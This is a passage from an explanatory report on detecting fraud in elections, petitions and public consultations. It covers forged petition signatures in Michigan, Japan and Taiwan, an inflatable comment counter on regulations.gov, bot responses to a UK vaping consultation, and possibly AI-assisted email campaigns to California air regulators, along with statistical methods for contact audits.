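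The tests have more trouble separating false ballots from those cast by real people under pressure. An employer who orders staff to vote for the governing party raises turnout and the party's share, as ballot-stuffing does, but every ballot matches a name in the poll book. This complicates the estimates for Russia's 2026 election. According to Meduza's *Novaya Gazeta Europe* (2026), a calculation based on the analyst Sergey Shpilkin's method put United Russia's support at about 34 percent without fraud, against an official result of nearly 58 percent. Khairutdinov (2026), in *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated*, similarly estimates that 18 million of the party's 30 million paper votes may be false. But Meduza's *Russian state officials say ruling party United Russia won 58%* (2026) attributes the high turnout to both ballot-stuffing and heavy use of state resources,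 so some of those 18 million votes may have come from real people.

Callen and Long add that a skilled cheat can invent numbers that fit the expected pattern. Software makes this easy, since anyone who can run a fraud test can adjust false results until they pass. Statistical tests are therefore most useful for choosing which ballot boxes to open and which poll books to check, and an election that passes them still needs a paper audit.

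### One entry, one person

For an online process, the equivalent rule is that each counted entry must trace to a different person. Suppose a town mails a single-use code to each of its 10,000 registered residents and asks them to vote on a new park. If residents use 2,300 codes but the database holds 2,340 votes, 40 votes have no matching resident. The system can store used codes separately from votes, so staff can compare the totals without learning how anyone voted. A resident may let an AI agent fill in the form, but the agent can't vote again without another code. A dishonest administrator could still add votes and mark unused codes as used, so the town also needs a contact audit.

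American federal agencies have no such list when they ask the public to comment on proposed rules. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the law doesn't require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to verify who they are. Nevertheless, regulations.gov, the government website that collects most of these comments, showed a running total for each proposed rule, and journalists used it to measure public interest.

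In July 2026 the analysts Christopher Marcum and Abigail Haddad showed how easily anyone could inflate the site's comment total. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) explains that the site asked people who attached a file whether it contained comments from more than one person or organization. Those who answered yes could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. On July 16 a docket about wilderness on public land showed 310 comments. Marcum and Haddad submitted one comment that claimed to represent 999,999 people or organizations, and the next day the total was over a million.

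The flaw had probably already misled the press. News outlets including the New York Times had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal by the White House budget office to change the rules for federal grants. The American Institute of Physics gave the figure as 496,769, of which the government had published just over 50,000. Readers could reasonably assume the rest were waiting for publication. The site explained its counting method only on a help page several clicks away, and Marcum and Haddad say they understood it only because someone had told them. The government eventually published 164,654 comments on the proposal, about a third of the total shown.

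The agency that runs the site removed the question on September 4, as Marcum and Haddad (2026) established from archived copies of its code. Six days later it relabeled the total as the number of submissions received, including unpublished ones. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad praise the change but point out that the old totals remain uncorrected. In October the wilderness docket still showed 1,037,743 submissions, with 4,477 published.

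To see whether others had used the loophole, Marcum and Haddad compared the number of comments received with the number published for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. The two numbers matched closely for most rules. But a maintenance order for a single model of Airbus aircraft listed 656,575 comments received and 4 published, and a rule about paying copyright royalties online listed 91,510 received and none published. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that anyone inflated these totals, though they know of no other explanation.

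A gap can also be innocent. The Environmental Protection Agency often publishes one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones, which probably explains much of the gap on a water rule with 121,798 comments received and 2,095 published. A docket could make such cases clear by accounting for every submission:

received = published + represented by a published letter + awaiting review + withheld

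Everyone could then see when a total doesn't add up, just as they can see 40 extra ballots at a polling place. Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law doesn't require agencies to consider the number of comments, but agencies would still benefit from seeing such discrepancies.

The September fix stops one submission from counting as a million, but the new total still counts submissions rather than people, so an AI agent that filed 10,000 separately worded comments would raise it by 10,000. A reader who audited bulk submissions from 2005 to 2020 commented on the July post that he expects removing the question to make more work for everyone, because groups that can't submit comments in bulk will send their supporters to the site one by one. He found inflated numbers only in bulk submissions that didn't come from legitimate organizations, and he would let only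 verified organizations submit in bulk.

Verification would deter groups that have a reputation to lose, but a number typed in by a trustworthy organization is still unproven. The organization should upload a list with one line for each supporter, so that officials can remove duplicates and contact a random sample of the rest. The site should count only the names left after those checks.

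## Verifying petition signatures

A petition obliges officials to act once enough eligible people have signed it. Anyone can write a name on a sheet, but officials can later check the names against the voter roll. The people who handle the sheets before that check want as many signatures as possible.

### Checking a paper petition

In Michigan, candidates for many offices need signatures to get on the ballot. The Michigan Bureau of Elections' *Staff Report on Fraudulent Nominating Petitions* (2022) describes how the state checks them. Staff first screen every sheet for missing information. The circulator, the person who collected the signatures, must have completed a certificate, and each line needs a name, address, date and signature. Staff subtract the lines that fail. A candidate who needs 15,000 signatures and has 17,000 left has a cushion of 2,000.

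Opponents can then challenge individual signatures. Staff examine a challenge only if it covers more signatures than the candidate's surplus over the required number, because a smaller one couldn't change the outcome. Staff can look up doubtful names in the state's voter file, which shows where a person is registered and holds a signature to compare. Limiting the review to these challenges saves a lot of work, but it relies on opponents to read the petition sheets, so a candidate nobody challenges gets a lighter check. In 2022, opponents had one week after the filing deadline to read them.

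An election office can instead check every signature. Nagoya's election board spent seven weeks doing this in 2010, when supporters of the mayor petitioned for a vote on dismissing the city assembly. The Japan Times (2010) reports that the board rejected 111,811 of the 465,602 signatures, which left the petition about 12,000 short.

### California's sampling rule

California lets counties check a random sample of signatures when a petition has more than 500, according to the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Special District Handbook*. The sample must contain at least 500 signatures or 3 percent of the total, whichever is greater, and the office has 30 working days to finish the check. A computer picks the signatures so that each has the same chance of being chosen.

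The California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations* sets out the calculation, which amounts to this formula:

valid signatures = N × (v / n) − d × A × (A − 1)

Here N is the number of signatures submitted, n is the sample size, v is the number of valid signatures in the sample, and d is the number of duplicates in the sample. A is N divided by n, the number of submitted signatures that each sampled signature represents.

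Suppose a campaign submits 100,000 signatures. Officials check 3,000 and find that 2,400 are valid and two are duplicates. Each sampled signature represents 33.3 submitted ones, so the estimate before duplicates is 80,000. The two duplicates reduce it by 2 × 33.3 × 32.3, or about 2,160, to roughly 77,800. In the regulation's example, two duplicates in a sample of 722 lower the estimate by an eighth, from 17,178 to 15,028.

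The formula deducts so many signatures for each duplicate because officials notice a duplicate only if both signatures are in the sample. Each signature has a 3 percent chance of being sampled, so the chance for both is about 0.03 × 0.03, or one in 1,111. One pair in the sample therefore suggests about 1,111 pairs in the whole petition. The formula deducts slightly less than that, presumably because counting one signature of the pair as invalid already removes 33 signatures.

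This gives the right answer on average, but the result for a single petition depends heavily on chance. Suppose 1,000 people signed twice, so only 79,000 of the 80,000 otherwise valid signatures should count.

| Pairs that land in the sample | Chance | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0 |
| One | 37% | 1,078 |
| Two | 16% | 2,156 |
| Three or more | 6% | 3,233 or more |

If the petition needed 79,500 signatures, it should fail, but four samples in ten would contain no duplicate pair, and the petition would then probably pass. One more or one fewer pair in the sample changes the estimate as much as 32 other invalid signatures. An office can avoid this problem by typing in all the names and searching the whole petition for repeats, as long as a clerk then rules out false matches. Otherwise, it should check every signature whenever the estimate is close to the threshold.

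Sampling measures the share of bad signatures well, but it doesn't show who produced them. The European Commission's *Guidelines and recommendations for practical implementation by Member States* suggests dividing a petition into batches before sampling if some sources look less reliable than others. Grouping the signatures by circulator would have been especially useful in Michigan.

### Michigan's spotless sheets

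In March 2022, Michigan election staff noticed nominating petitions that looked too tidy. Petition sheets get folded, scuffed and rained on when circulators carry them around on clipboards, but these showed no wear. Nearly every line was also full, although circulators tend to hand in some half-empty sheets because they collect for several counties at once. The forgers had imitated honest mistakes, such as writing a birth date instead of the signing date.

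Forgers had passed some petition sheets around a table, each filling in one line in different handwriting. A few of these sheets reached the Bureau with blank lines scattered among the completed ones. Staff looked up the names and found voters who had died or moved away years earlier, so they concluded that the forgers were using an old mailing list. Many of the signers' names also appeared to be misspelled.

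The Bureau identified 36 circulators who had submitted at least 68,000 invalid signatures in ten petition drives. It pulled every sheet they had submitted, compared a selection of the signatures with the voter file, found no matches and discarded all the sheets. This was much faster than checking all 68,000 signatures individually, but it could have discarded real voters' signatures along with the forgeries. To guard against this, staff restored sheets if the selective check showed that the circulator had collected real signatures, and they cleared at least one circulator whom challengers had accused.

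Five Republican candidates for governor of Michigan, including two leading contenders, didn't have enough valid signatures, according to PBS's *Michigan election bureau says two leading Republican candidates for governor filed fraudulent* (2022). The state's election bureau had no reason to believe that any candidate knew about the forgeries. The same circulators had worked for several campaigns, and two candidates for one judgeship had received almost identical sheets, with the names in the same order. An office that reviews each petition separately would miss this kind of evidence.

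Michigan changed its review procedures afterwards. The Michigan Bureau of Elections' *Staff Memo on Petition Sheets Showing Clear Indications of Fraud* (2024) describes how staff found clearly fraudulent sheets again two years later, so catching the first group evidently didn't deter everyone.

### The Aichi recall

In 2020, campaigners in the Japanese prefecture of Aichi tried to recall Governor Hideaki Omura over an art exhibition. They collected about 435,000 signatures, roughly half of the 860,000 they needed, according to Unseen Japan's *The Crash and Burn of the Aichi Gubernatorial Recall Campaign*. Recall Elections Blog's *Japan* (2021) reports that officials rejected 83 percent as apparent forgeries and that 48 percent of the names weren't on the voter roll. Ten years earlier, the board in Nagoya, the prefecture's capital, had rejected 24 percent of signatures.

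These figures also show the limits of comparing names with the roll. At least 35 percent of the signatures, or about 150,000, looked forged but used the names of registered voters. Officials needed other evidence to reject those, and some came from the fingerprints that signers had to add to the petition form. The Japan Times (2021) reports that one person's prints appeared beside many names, and that a town assembly member who helped run the campaign later admitted in an interview to stamping his finger beside signatures in a single handwriting.

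Two regional newspapers discovered that the campaign had used part-time workers in Saga, a city on another island, to copy out many of the names. A court convicted the former head of an advertising company of recruiting them and gave him a suspended sentence of 16 months. According to The Japan Times (2022), the verdict covered the signatures of just 71 voters. Officials could reject some 360,000 signatures because they looked wrong, but proving in court who had written each one was far harder.

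### Dead signers in Taiwan

Taiwan's recall campaigns of 2025 pitted supporters of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) against those of the opposition Kuomintang (KMT). A recall there begins with a proposal signed by 1 percent of a district's voters. A second petition must then be signed by 10 percent before a recall vote can take place. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that nine proposals against DPP lawmakers contained 986 signatures of people who had died and more than 600 duplicates.

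Signatures in the names of dead people exposed the forgery, because party workers had copied names from membership lists that still included people who had died. The Diplomat (2025) reports that one organizer withdrew after finding his late mother's signature twice on his own petition. But most of the copied names belonged to living people. In two of the nine proposals, both from the city of Taichung, prosecutors counted 4,258 forged signatures, more than four times the number of dead signers in all nine. A court convicted 34 party workers in that case, and most received suspended sentences. Su and Ko (2026), in *Court gives mostly suspended sentences in recall forgery case*, report that prosecutors alleged the two leaders had their staff shuffle the forged forms to avoid detection.

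One of the Taichung proposals needed 2,235 signatures, and the local election commission passed it after counting 2,360. According to the Taipei Times (2025), prosecutors later established that only 640 were genuine. The commission had counted the forgeries, nearly three quarters of the total, because the names belonged to real voters in the district.

Forms that look correct can deceive the organizer too. In Chiayi City, the election commission sent a 65-year-old woman a notice confirming that she had signed a recall proposal. She hadn't, and she went public with a lawyer, exposing forgery in a petition that had 2,505 forms, well over the 2,159 required. The campaign's leader told the Taipei Times (2025) that he had accepted forms from "eager members of the public" and couldn't verify them, and he abandoned the drive. The Chiayi District Prosecutors Office later said that KMT staff had taken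 the names from the party's database and that the lead petitioner was unaware of the forgery.

The two parties disagree about who cheated more. A DPP spokesperson told the Taipei Times (2025) that election officers had found 1,923 dead signers in the KMT's campaigns and 12 in those that citizens' groups ran against KMT lawmakers. The KMT's chairman accused the commission of checking his party's petitions more strictly. *KMT claims recall vote petitions contain forgeries* (Kuo, Lai and Chao, 2025) reports that a KMT lawmaker counted 157,226 problematic signatures in the later petitions against her colleagues. The commission replied that it excludes duplicates but doesn't treat them as forgeries. The distinction is sensible, because someone who forgets signing in January may well sign again in March. The convictions establish that KMT staff forged thousands of signatures, but not how strictly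 officials checked the other side's petitions.

The KMT also proposed that every signer attach a photocopy of their identity card. Forging a signature would then require more than a membership list. But the rule would deter some genuine signers and leave campaigns holding thousands of copied identity cards, and AI can fake such copies.

### Why people forge signatures

The motive in Michigan was apparently money. Circulators who are paid per signature can fill a sheet faster by forging signatures than by collecting them, and Michigan Public (2022) reports that the Bureau linked the forgeries to the high payments. The Bureau cites reports that circulators were hard to find in 2022 and that the average cost of a signature had risen from $5–$7 to $20. At that price, the 68,000 invalid signatures would have cost the campaigns as much as $1.36 million, though the firms that hired the circulators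 presumably kept part of it.

Paying circulators by the hour, or only for signatures that the campaign has checked, would remove that temptation. Neither would have helped in Yilan County, Taiwan. Focus Taiwan reports that prosecutors there accused local KMT officials of paying nine office chiefs NT$100 to NT$150 an hour (about $3 to $5) to forge around 4,000 signatures in two days. Even if all nine worked eight hours on both days at the higher rate, each signature would have cost about 18 cents.

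The Yilan campaign needed 3,653 valid signatures by February 3 and had 3,100 from real supporters. It added 1,106 of the forgeries and submitted 4,206. Wang and Shih (2026) report in *KMT Yilan official receives 18 months for recall campaign fraud* that a court sentenced the head of the party's local chapter to 18 months in prison. Rules about pay protect a campaign from circulators who cheat it, but a campaign that intends to cheat the election office can still forge signatures using salaried staff, volunteers or software.

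### Two kinds of online petition

According to Full Fact's *Is it possible to repeatedly sign a parliamentary petition* (2019), people signing a petition on the UK Parliament's site need only tick a box to confirm that they are entitled to sign, enter a name, email address, country and postcode, and click a link in an email. Full Fact's staff tried to sign three times from one email account under different false names. The site allows two signatures per email address, so it accepted the first two and refused the third. About 1 percent of the signatures on the petition in question, which called for the UK to stay in the European Union, shared an email address.

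The European Citizens' Initiative is a petition that asks the European Commission to propose a law. *Regulation (EU) 2019/788 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires a million signers, with minimum numbers in at least a quarter of the member states. Each state has three months to verify its own citizens' signatures and may check only a random sample. The European Commission's *Summary of the rules* lists the information each country requires from signers. Belgium requires a national register number, while Germany and Denmark require only details such as a name, address and date of birth. In many countries, people can also sign with their official electronic identity.

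| | UK Parliament site | European Citizens' Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| What a signer provides | Name, email address, country, postcode | Name with address and birth date, or an identity number, or an electronic identity |
| Who checks | Site staff, who look for suspicious activity | National authorities, who check each signer's details or a sample |
| What success brings | A government response at 10,000, consideration for debate at 100,000 | A formal reply from the Commission at one million |
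| Signatures that failed | 77,000 removed in 2016, more than 3 million left | 154,082 of 1,448,270 in 2025–26 |

Staff of the UK Parliament petitions site removed 77,000 signatures from a petition for a second referendum on leaving the European Union. They confirmed the number when they rejected a later petition, UK Parliament's *An authenticity check on people supporting petition for 2nd EU referendum*. IBTimes UK's *EU referendum petition trolled by 4chan pranksters* (2016) attributes the removed signatures to automated scripts. They made up about 2.5 percent of the total, since more than three million signatures remained, according to The Independent's *EU referendum petition*.

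In their response to the UK Parliament petition *Make petitions online require identifying security to stop petition corruption*, the site's staff say that they block bots and disposable email addresses and monitor signing patterns, and that ideally a cheat "would never realise that they have failed." Keeping the details secret makes it harder for cheats to adapt, but nobody outside the site can tell how many fake signatures staff missed, so the public has to take the total on trust.

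The light check was probably good enough for this petition. Even if 96 percent of the remaining signatures had been false, the rest would still have exceeded the 100,000 needed for a debate. The staff also argue that a petition site should make signing easy, and a debate in Parliament doesn't change the law by itself. But the same check can't show that three million people wanted a second referendum, and it would be far too weak for a petition that could remove someone from office.

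*Stop Destroying Videogames* (better known as Stop Killing Games) shows what a stricter check can do. The initiative calls on publishers to leave the games they have sold playable. In July 2025, its founder feared that a botnet, a network of computers under one operator's control, had added huge numbers of fake signatures. PC Gamer's *Stop Killing Games surges past its goals* reports that he thought perhaps only 600,000 or 700,000 were real. Fakes wouldn't have invalidated the genuine signatures, but they could have led supporters to think the campaign had already reached its target and no longer needed them.

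The European Commission's *14th valid initiative ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’ submitted to the Commission for examination* (2026) reports that national authorities verified 1,294,188 of the initiative's signatures, enough to meet the minimum in 24 countries. Gfinity Esports' *Stop Killing Games Just Cleared the EU Barrier Publishers Hoped It Wouldn’t* (2026) gives the number submitted as 1,448,270, so 89 percent passed. The Commission replied to the initiative in June 2026.

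The 11 percent that failed weren't necessarily fakes. According to heise online's *Citizens' initiative*, national authorities check citizenship, age and whether the details are correct and complete. A real supporter who entered the wrong number could therefore fail. The UK site's lower share of removals doesn't necessarily mean that it had fewer fakes, because its staff removed only what looked suspicious, while the European authorities had to find grounds for accepting each signature they counted.

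### Real names without consent

Comparing names with an official record works as well online as on paper. An AI agent can invent a million signers, open an email account for each, click every confirmation link and spread the signatures over several weeks so that they look natural. The UK site's checks might well miss these invented signers, but a national authority would find no such citizens in its records.

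Comparing a petition with the voter roll doesn't catch forgeries that use real voters' names. Many American voter rolls are public, and criminals trade leaked files of names, addresses and birth dates. The forgers in Michigan and Taiwan gave themselves away by copying old lists that included people who had died or moved. Software can remove those people from a list first, and it doesn't make the spelling mistakes that tired people make. On paper, a forger still has to imitate each voter's signature, which makes forgeries easier to catch where officials have a signature on file and compare the two. European states don't have to authenticate signatures, even on paper.

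The European rules are weakest here because the Commission's guidelines require states to check whether a signer's details are coherent, but not whether the person wanted to sign. Officials may write to signers only when inconsistent details raise a reasonable suspicion of fraud. Details copied from an accurate source are consistent, so they never trigger a letter. The limit exists so that nobody has to act twice to support one petition.

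The notice in Chiayi avoids that objection because genuine signers could ignore it. An office can send such notices to a random sample of the signatures it has accepted, using the addresses on the voter roll and asking only people who did not sign to respond. In Taichung, where 73 percent of the signatures on one petition were forged, notices to five random signers would have had a more than 99 percent chance of reaching at least one victim. Some victims would ignore the letter, so the sample has to be larger in practice, and a contact audit that follows up by phone gives a better estimate. European authorities would have to act quickly, because they must destroy the signatures within three months of certifying the result unless they are needed for legal or administrative proceedings.

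Signing in with an electronic identity, as Estonia's online voters do, prevents most of this misuse. But it excludes people who don't have one or can't use it, so most petitions will need to keep another way to sign. Officials should then sample the two groups separately and send most of their notices to people who signed without logging in.

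## Dealing with fake comments in public consultations

In a public consultation, a government asks for people's views before it decides something. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires federal agencies to invite and consider comments on the rules they propose. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer such comments in government jobs, explain that under the act an argument counts for its substance, regardless of how many people make it.

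A consultation is an open call, so officials have no list of participants to check names against. The voter roll can't serve as that list, because it leaves out many people and groups who may take part. For example, the valid responses to the UK government's 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping included 896 from organizations and 248 from people aged 13 to 17 (UK government, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation*, 2024).

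How much harm a fake comment does depends on how officials use it.

| What the comment offers | Example | Does it matter who sent it? |
|---|---|---|
| An argument | "The fee ignores the cost of rewiring old houses" | Not much, because officials can check the claim |
| Testimony | "Rewiring my house cost $4,000" | Yes, because an invented person has no house |
| A vote | "I oppose this rule" | Yes, and so does how often they sent it |

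Most consultations attract too few comments to need elaborate defenses. Marcum and Paine analyzed 62,432 dockets, the public files on proposed rules, and found an average of about 317 published comments in each. A few enormous dockets raise that average, and such dockets are becoming more common. Published comments rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. An agency should have its defenses ready before a comment period opens, since it can't build them in the few weeks the period usually lasts.

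### Rate limits and email confirmation

A rate limit caps how many entries a website accepts from one internet address in a given time. It stops a careless operator, such as the one behind most of the responses to the UK's vaping consultation, which arrived in rapid succession from a small number of addresses. But an operator can get around the limit by spreading responses over time and across addresses. The consultation was open for 56 days, so software could have filed the same 90,835 responses at about 1,620 a day. With a limit of 20 a day per address, that would have taken only 82 addresses.

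Hundreds of people at a university or office often share one IP address. When an address reaches the comment limit, the site should therefore ask for an extra step instead of rejecting the comment.

A consultation can email each commenter a confirmation link, as the UK Parliament's petition site does with people who sign. This protects people whose names and email addresses have been bought by someone filing fake comments, because the link goes to them. But it fails if the person filing the comments enters a real name with a newly created email address.

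### Grouping duplicates

Officials next have to reduce the comments to a number that people can read. In its 2017 docket on net neutrality, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 25 million comments, 18 million of which were duplicates or fakes, according to Jensen's *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Reading those 18 million at one minute each would take one official about 150 years of full-time work.

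Software can group identical letters so that an official reads the letter once and records the number of copies. This saves a great deal of work but doesn't show whether the senders are real. An earlier British consultation, on plain packaging for cigarettes, received 668,433 responses, of which 665,989 came from organized campaigns. Grouping the campaign responses would have left officials with 2,444 others to read, but wouldn't have shown how many of the campaign responses came from people who had agreed to send one.

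AI models make fake letter campaigns harder to detect because they can word every letter differently. Officials can still group comments by argument. In the vaping consultation, the health department used software to sort individuals' written answers by the words they had in common, and at least two officials then reviewed each group alongside sample quotations. This method can group reworded letters, but such a group is much weaker evidence of a campaign than a thousand identical letters, because people who independently dislike a fee will often give the same reasons.

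### The UK vaping consultation

The UK's consultation ran from October 12 to December 6, 2023, and drew 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care attributed 90,835 of them, or 76 percent, to bots and analyzed the remaining 27,921.

The department relied largely on metadata, the information a website logs about each response, such as its arrival time and internet address. The suspicious responses came at high frequency from few addresses, and many were copies of one another. They also didn't follow the path a person would take through the form. The department hasn't disclosed its exact tests, but one such sign would be an answer to a question on a page the respondent had never opened.

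Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later obtained the flagged responses through a freedom of information request. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), they found that none of the responses used any of the form's 27 boxes for written answers. All but two answered only three questions, and more than 99.9 percent of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

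Counting every response would have put opposition to the restrictions at 81.3 percent, but once the flagged responses were excluded, 79.6 percent of respondents supported the restrictions. The operator had sent far more responses than it needed to reverse the result. If all 27,921 valid respondents had answered the question, about 16,500 false answers would have been enough to put supporters in the minority. An operator who sent only that many, spread them over several weeks and added a few sentences of text would have been much harder to catch.

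Maani and Gilmore couldn't check the department's work because it refused to release the metadata. The refusal matters because the government had proposed the restrictions, and nearly all the responses it discarded opposed them. Still, the answers were so uniform that the department's conclusion is convincing. In a less obvious case, an agency could let an outside auditor inspect the metadata in confidence.

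Nobody has established who sent the responses. The researchers think their scale and consistency suggest a coordinated campaign, but they had no evidence of who ran or funded it. The Guardian described the senders as AI bots, but the study doesn't identify the technology, and a simple script can tick three boxes. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls this the first documented evidence of large-scale automated interference in a formal consultation on public health.

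Even the corrected figure of 79.6 percent doesn't measure British opinion, because respondents chose whether to take part. People aged 75 or over made up 2.4 percent of them but 8.7 percent of the population. The department removed the fake responses, which made the total more accurate but no more representative, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

### Emails to Southern California's air regulator

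The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have charged fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

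The Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform" (Government Technology, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. He didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

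CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, about 4 percent sent an email, which isn't implausible for real supporters. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that Clevinger denies the company used AI in this campaign but confirms that clients can use it to personalize messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly skeptical of the denial.

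The district's staff had noticed several oddities. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Messages in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address. That address shows that a platform sent them, but a legitimate campaign might also send its supporters' letters from its own server.

Staff then contacted 172 of the people named in the emails. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it. The district said this was too few replies to draw a "definitive conclusion" about the whole batch. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district's staff also became suspicious of the emails after examining language patterns and metadata, but did not definitively conclude that AI had written them.

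It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the decision. The Los Angeles Times, citing people inside the agency, reported that they almost certainly influenced it. But Klink says almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Two members would have had to change sides to reverse the vote.

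### How many people must answer a contact audit

The district's inquiry was a small contact audit in which three of the five people who replied, or 60 percent, denied writing the emails. If the five were a random sample of everyone named in the emails, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share who hadn't written them would run from about 15 to 95 percent. If the true share were 15 percent, three or more denials in five would happen only about one time in forty, as would three or fewer if it were 95 percent. The replies are therefore compatible with either a mostly genuine campaign or an almost entirely forged one.

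Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because people who answer may differ from those who don't. Someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has a good reason to reply, while someone who did send the email may ignore the question. Suppose only 1 percent of the emails lacked consent. A random sample of 172 people would still have a one in four chance of including at least three victims. If three victims and two genuine senders replied, the result would match the district's.

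A higher response rate helps with both problems. The first row of the table shows the district's actual result, and the other rows show what it would have learned from more replies if 60 percent of them had still been denials.

| Replies from 172 people | Denials | Likely share of all emails, if people who reply are typical | Possible share of the 172, whatever the others would say |
|---|---|---|---|
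| 5 (3%) | 3 | 15–95% | 2–99% |
| 50 (29%) | 30 | 45–74% | 17–88% |
| 100 (58%) | 60 | 50–70% | 35–77% |
| 150 (87%) | 90 | 52–68% | 52–65% |

With about 100 replies, the district could have estimated the share of the 172 people who hadn't written to within ten percentage points, as long as those who replied were typical. To show that most of the 172 hadn't written, regardless of what those who didn't reply would have said, it would have needed 87 denials. If 60 percent of those who replied denied writing, that would have required 145 replies, or a response rate of 84 percent.

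An agency is more likely to get such a response rate if it picks fewer people and tries harder to reach each one. Suppose one office asks 50 people whether they wrote the comments filed under their names and hears from 45, while another asks 1,000 and hears from 50. If 60 percent of the replies at each office are denials, the first office knows that between 54 and 64 percent of its sample didn't write the comments. The second has more replies but knows only that the share is between 3 and 98 percent.

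Staff should phone, write to and, if necessary, visit people, using contact details that staff have found themselves. They should also show each person the letter submitted in their name, because someone who tapped a button in an online advertisement two months earlier may have agreed to a message without seeing the text, and may honestly deny having written it.

A smaller inquiry can establish that some forgery took place. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an industry association called the Common Sense Coalition used the Speak4 platform to send emails to members of the regional air board. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request, and the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of them, or about 12 percent, were sent without the named person's consent. These figures come from *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents'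 Identities*, a Sierra Club press release published by CleanTechnica. Because the emails went privately to board members, residents couldn't check a public file for their own names.

Officials can also detect fake comments by replying to them. Takemura reports that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, but the constituents named as senders hadn't written them and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick is facing scrutiny over that campaign too.

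Twenty-two California officials have asked prosecutors to investigate the Los Angeles and Bay Area campaigns, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. Investigators could compel the companies to produce their consent records, which would show more than any audit by mail, because a genuine campaign should be able to document when each person agreed and to what.

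### AI-written comments and fake comments

A comment is fake if the person it names did not consent to it, whether a human or a machine wrote it. News coverage often treats AI-written comments as fake, but a machine can write a comment with the named person's consent.

| | The named person agreed | The named person didn't agree, or doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | A resident's own letter | A letter that a campaign worker made up under a neighbor's name |
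| Software wrote it | A letter that a resident asked an AI model to draft | Letters that an AI agent files under names from a leaked list |

Only the comments in the right-hand column are fake. Modern Action, an advocacy website, offers the kind of help shown in the lower left. Its users pick a bill in Congress and say whether they support it and why, and the site drafts a message for them to edit and send. Such help may matter most to people who write poorly or have never read a regulation. An agency that rejected every machine-drafted letter would favor people who can write well or hire a lawyer.

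Even a perfect detector of AI text would therefore not show an agency which comments to discard. It would have been useless in the vaping consultation, where the flagged responses contained no text. A real detector also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of the comments that people wrote themselves, 400 people in a docket of 20,000 genuine letters would be falsely accused. The Southern California staff examined the language of the emails and still couldn't establish whether AI had produced them.

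The wording of letters can still help auditors decide where to look. If 300 letters from different towns share an unusual phrase or the same factual mistake, staff can audit one sample of those letters and another of the rest. If a much higher share of the supposed senders in the first sample deny sending their letters, that is good evidence against that group of letters, whether people or machines wrote them.

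### Labeling or removal

Removing comments makes sense when the evidence covers each of them, as the metadata did in the vaping case. In Southern California, three people's denials that they had written emails would not have justified deleting 20,000 of them. At least two of the senders were genuine, and thousands more may have been. When the evidence is mixed, an agency can leave the comments in the file with a label explaining what is in doubt, and exclude them from any total. It should withdraw a comment if the person whose name is on it objects, but keep a copy for investigators.

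Congress is considering a bill that would make some of this labeling compulsory. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) covers comments that federal agencies accept electronically. It would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each one, and to label mass comments, which it defines as large volumes of identical or substantively identical comments that different signatories submit in an organized campaign. An agency could publish a single copy of a mass comment if it stated how many it had received. The White House budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance, and each agency would have a year to adopt a policy on mass and computer-generated comments.

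The sponsor, Rep. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, argues in a statement from his office that the bill would keep automated content from drowning out Americans' voices. An earlier version passed the House without opposition on a voice vote in May 2024, according to Government Executive's *House bill targets AI-generated comments in rulemaking* (2024). It reached the Senate's calendar that December, the last action recorded in FastDemocracy's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024). Modern Action reports that a House committee approved an amended version of the new bill by only 24 votes to 19.

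The requirement to check for a human would catch scripts like the one in the vaping consultation. But it tests who submits the comment, and whose name is on it matters more. The check would let through a paid worker who pasted in 500 letters under other people's names, and it might block a disabled citizen who had an AI agent file a single letter.

The count on each label would be better than the old regulations.gov counter, which anyone could inflate, but it would still be a count of submissions, not people. If nobody contacted a sample of the senders, the label could make a false number look official. Publishing only one copy of a letter might also hide the senders' names, so people who were impersonated couldn't find out. Agencies that do this should let people search for their own name.

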